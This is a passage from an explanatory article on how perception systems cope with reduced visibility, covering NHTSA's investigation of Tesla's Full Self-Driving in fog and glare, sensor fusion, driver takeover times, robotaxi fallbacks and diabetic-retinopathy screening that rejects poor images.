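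0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.65, 0.80.

For n pictures and a guarantee of 80%, the tester ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up. Here that is the eighth score, 0.65. On a new picture, the system keeps every label with a score of at most 0.65, which means a confidence of at least 0.35.

| New picture of a pedestrian | Pedestrian | Post | Cyclist | Labels kept |
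|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Pedestrian |
| Dusk | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | Pedestrian, post |
| Fog | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Post |

At dusk, the car can treat the two labels as a sign of doubt and slow down. The guarantee comes from ranking ten scores, nine from old pictures and one from the new picture. If all ten pictures come from the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is no higher than the cut-off and the set includes the true label.

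This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the ten pictures could swap places without changing the probabilities. Fog breaks that assumption. If the nine old pictures show clear days and the new one shows fog, the new picture's score will probably be among the highest. The last row of the table shows the dangerous result, a single wrong label with no sign of doubt. If half of all pedestrians in fog get a confidence below 0.35, the sets contain the true label for them only half the time, whatever rate was guaranteed.

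Including some bad weather in the labelled pictures helps only to a limited extent, because the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the pictures show night scenes, a system can reach 95% overall with 99% by day and only 59% at night. A tester can set a separate cut-off for each condition, but a 99% guarantee then needs at least 99 independent pictures per condition, which in practice means at least 99 separate recordings. The car also needs a reliable weather monitor to identify the current condition. The guarantee covers only the labels of objects that the system has detected, so it doesn't apply to a pedestrian the system has missed.

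Patel and Jung found the same difficulty with uncertainty thresholds in their lidar experiments, but they had too few recordings to determine how often such monitors fail. Most public evidence from the road is about crashes, and most of that concerns one manufacturer.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and developed a degradation detection system, which it sent to new and existing cars by software update.

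NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on October 17, 2024, after four reported crashes. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure of the system's engineering controls to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. The investigation first covered 2,410,002 vehicles. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from the website CarComplaints, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in one of the crashes. The other three involved Model 3s, with one alleged injury.

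By March 18, 2026, when NHTSA closed this first stage, it had reworded the alleged defect to say that FSD's degradation detection fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. The two versions would need different pass criteria in a test. A car that sees poorly could pass under the newer version if it warned its driver in time, whereas the older version might require it to slow down by itself.

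The closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings where FSD did not detect the impairment or gave a late alert. In each of those, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

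Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, had it been installed. An earlier alert could have affected those three without preventing them, and on Tesla's account the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

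The nine crashes can't give a failure rate, because when the monitor works there is no crash to investigate. To calculate one, Tesla would have to count how often its cars met poor visibility and how often a warning came in time. The count of crashes is also doubtful, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes a separate audit of crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. Letters from Tesla show that NHTSA asked for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on eight in March 2026, but they don't show whether those incidents resembled the nine crashes.

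The second stage, an engineering analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA extended its concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", and added six recent incidents that may be related. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. It does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

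### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect an object and classify one in clear light, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions. An outsider could compare those distances with the car's stopping distance.

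NHTSA also wants to know how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view and the system recognising it, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and FSD disengaging. Suppose the first two intervals total 1.5 seconds and the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to respond. A car at 100 km/h would then travel 111 metres before the driver brakes. Making the software half a second faster would shorten that distance by 14 metres.

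NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between misses and false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency asks why and requests any safety tests. A silent yellow message is less likely to annoy drivers, but they are also less likely to notice it. NHTSA requests the counts of correct warnings, false warnings and misses for two versions of the monitor, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data behind them. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses.

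The agency also quotes Tesla's public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". These statements matter because drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but on August 6 the agency extended the deadline for the question about needless braking to September 23, according to an NHTSA memo (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an overview from October 2026, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility investigation and mentions no recall from it. In late November, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to a first group of owners. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better speed handling in bad weather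 but don't mention degradation detection.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two of Musk's arguments for cameras. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), and that cameras and neural networks should suffice because people drive with eyes and a brain. Jalopnik responds that the low-visibility conditions that impair cameras have little effect on radar or lidar. This is right about radar, but fog also impairs lidar.

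The comparison with people shows that driving by sight is possible, which nobody disputes. But people also crash in fog, and a radar can measure the speed of a vehicle that no eye could make out. The claim about noise deserves more attention, because a second sensor really can make a system worse. The result depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a camera and a radar err independently at these invented rates:

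| | Camera | Radar | Brake if either reports | Brake only if both report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, clear weather | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 6% |
| Misses, fog | 60% | 6% | 3.6% | 62% |
| False alarms on an empty road | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% | 0.002% |

If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the radar reports an object, adding the radar raises false alarms from 0.1% to 2.1%, the problem Musk complains about. If both must agree, false alarms almost vanish, but in fog the car misses any object its camera misses. The Ford in Philadelphia had both sensors and did not brake when the camera gave no confirmation.

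Better software weights each sensor's reports by how well the sensor is working at the time. Suppose the radar reports an object and the camera doesn't. In clear weather, the radar's report multiplies the odds that something is there by 0.95/0.02, or about 48, and the camera's empty report multiplies them by 0.01. Together they roughly halve the odds, so the car should trust the camera. In fog, the camera's empty report multiplies the odds by only 0.6, and the two together raise them about 28-fold. The same readings now call for the opposite response, and the software can choose correctly only if a monitor recognises the fog. Because a car with a poor monitor will lose much of the benefit of a second sensor, the dispute over radar is partly about how well cars detect degraded sensors.

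Tesla uses direct photon counting to deal with glare, and on an earnings call in April 2025 it described this as a breakthrough that eliminates the resulting loss of performance. If the phrase means that the network receives the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture, the idea has some merit, because processing for human viewers can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. But raw counts can't recover light that a saturated cell failed to record, or remove the noise that flare adds. Suppose the road sends 1,000 photons to a cell and a pedestrian's coat sends 800. The difference of 200 is 4.7 times the noise, which is √1,800, or about 42. If flare adds 8,000 photons to both, the difference is still 200, but even with perfect counting the noise rises to about 133 and the ratio falls to 1.5.

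Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on the method on July 22, 2025, but Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep it confidential. A year later, NHTSA was still asking for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that use the method. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of cameras. The document's conclusions are not public.

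Measured results favour combining sensors. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared a detector that used cameras and lidar with one that used only lidar, on the nuScenes recordings. The combined detector scored 68.2 against 62.9 in dry weather and 69.9 against 59.2 in rain, so the gain doubled when the lidar's data got noisier. At night it scored 42.8 against 35.4, which was better but still poor. The experiment did not include radar or thick fog. In 2025, the same design lost 14% of its score when Kumar and colleagues tested it on artificially damaged recordings. Vehicles with more sensors also still need a monitor. Zoox's robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, and smoke still led to a recall.

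A fairer test of Musk's claim would be to drive one car with cameras and radar repeatedly through measured fog, dust and low sun, running the software with and without the radar data. Tesla sold cars with radar until 2021 and may have run a similar test. NHTSA has asked for the results of any validation in reduced visibility from before and after the switch away from radar, which would be better evidence than either side's arguments.

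### Handing over to the driver

A warning helps only if the driver has time to act on it. The table shows how far a car travels at constant speed between the warning and the driver's first action.

| Time to take over | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 m | 28 m | 36 m |
| 2.5 seconds | 35 m | 69 m | 90 m |
| 5 seconds | 69 m | 139 m | 181 m |
| 10 seconds | 139 m | 278 m | 361 m |

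At 100 km/h on a dry road, a driver who takes over in 2.5 seconds needs 133 metres to stop: 69 metres before braking begins and 64 metres of braking. An alert half a second before impact leaves 14 metres. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in certain motorway traffic, the driver normally has ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car at 100 km/h travels nearly three times that distance in ten seconds. The system therefore has to alert the driver when it detects the fog, because an alert triggered by an obstacle will come too late.

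The car can also slow down while it waits for the driver to take over. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during the ten seconds, it covers 178 metres instead of 278 and slows to 28 km/h. This does little harm if the driver takes over at once, and far less than a crash would if the driver is asleep.

In a supervised system such as FSD, the driver should already be watching the road and so should be able to take over quickly. Tesla checks the driver's attention mainly with a cabin camera. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this camera-based monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so the monitoring can fail in the same glare that blinds the road cameras. Tesla says version 15 monitors drivers in hats and sunglasses more reliably, but that version also makes the monitoring less strict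 in the faster driving profiles.

Tests of how drivers take over from an automated system should use fog, an opaque film or a bright lamp to trigger the system's real visibility monitor, instead of sounding the alert by hand. The tester records when the view gets worse, when the alert comes and when the driver brakes or steers effectively. Some drivers should wear sunglasses. The test should also cover an equal distance in good visibility to count false warnings, because drivers who get too many may ignore a real one.

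### When nobody is at the wheel

A robotaxi has no driver to warn. NHTSA raised this in a letter to Tesla about the company's planned ride-hailing service, citing the open visibility investigation. Each of the remaining fallbacks depends on something that bad conditions can remove.

| Fallback | What it needs | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | An estimate of how far the car can see | Faster traffic behind |
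| Stop | A place out of traffic, and enough sight to reach it | No shoulder, or fog that hides the stopped car |
| Ask a remote worker | A connection, a clear picture and time | The same dirty lens or thick fog |
| Decline to answer | Someone else who can examine the case | Distance, cost and waiting time |

Slowing down is often the best choice, because it keeps the car moving while letting it stop within the distance at which it can detect obstacles. In the invented example used earlier, the coat became detectable at 54 metres when visibility was 100 metres. With a one-second reaction time on a wet road, a car can stop within that distance from 62 km/h. When visibility is 50 metres, the maximum safe speed is 40 km/h.

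Stopping in the lane may not be the safest response to poor visibility. On a wet road, a driver at 100 km/h needs 124 metres to stop, and so will hit a car standing in the lane if fog limits visibility to 100 metres. To reach a shoulder or a side street, a robotaxi has to start while it can still see well enough to find one. A car whose view can be blocked suddenly, for example by mud from a lorry, needs a second sensor or a very recent record of the road to get out of the way.

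Remote workers are useful when the car has stopped and the picture is clear but puzzling. They can't see through mud on the lens any better than the software can. At 50 km/h, a car also covers 69 metres while it waits five seconds for their reply. They make mistakes in good conditions too, as the wrong answer about the Austin school bus showed. The company should measure how often remote workers recognise that a picture is too poor to judge.

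### Declining to answer in Thai clinics

Medical systems can refuse a bad picture without causing a crash, but the refusal still burdens someone. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the software looked for damage that can lead to blindness. It rejected pictures that were too blurred or dark to grade reliably.

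In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 eye pictures. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and in a bright room the pupil shrinks and lets less light into the camera. A patient whose picture failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses were frustrated because some rejected pictures looked good enough to them.

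The strict limit was meant to prevent wrong all-clears, which can lead to people losing their sight. But refusing to grade poor pictures can also leave disease untreated. In an invented example, a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and the system declines to grade pictures from 210 people, including 21 who have it. If half of those referred never see the specialist, 10 or 11 people with the disease go untreated. If the system instead graded the poor pictures and missed a quarter of the disease in them, it would overlook about five people. Which policy is better depends on how many patients reach the specialist, which no test of the software can measure. Taking better pictures, for example by darkening the room with a curtain, might help more than either policy.

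Later field results are better. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues followed more than 7,600 patients in Thailand for *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022). The system found 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while specialists who checked the same pictures found 85%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it.

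Poor pictures remain a problem. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 4,537 patients from routine use of Google's system in southern India. Only 3,941 had a picture that human graders could read, and about 13% did not. Among the readable pictures, the system found 97% of the severe cases. If severe disease was equally common among the remaining patients, the system could have found only about 84% of all severe cases from a readable picture. Patients without one depended on a second photograph or a visit to a doctor.
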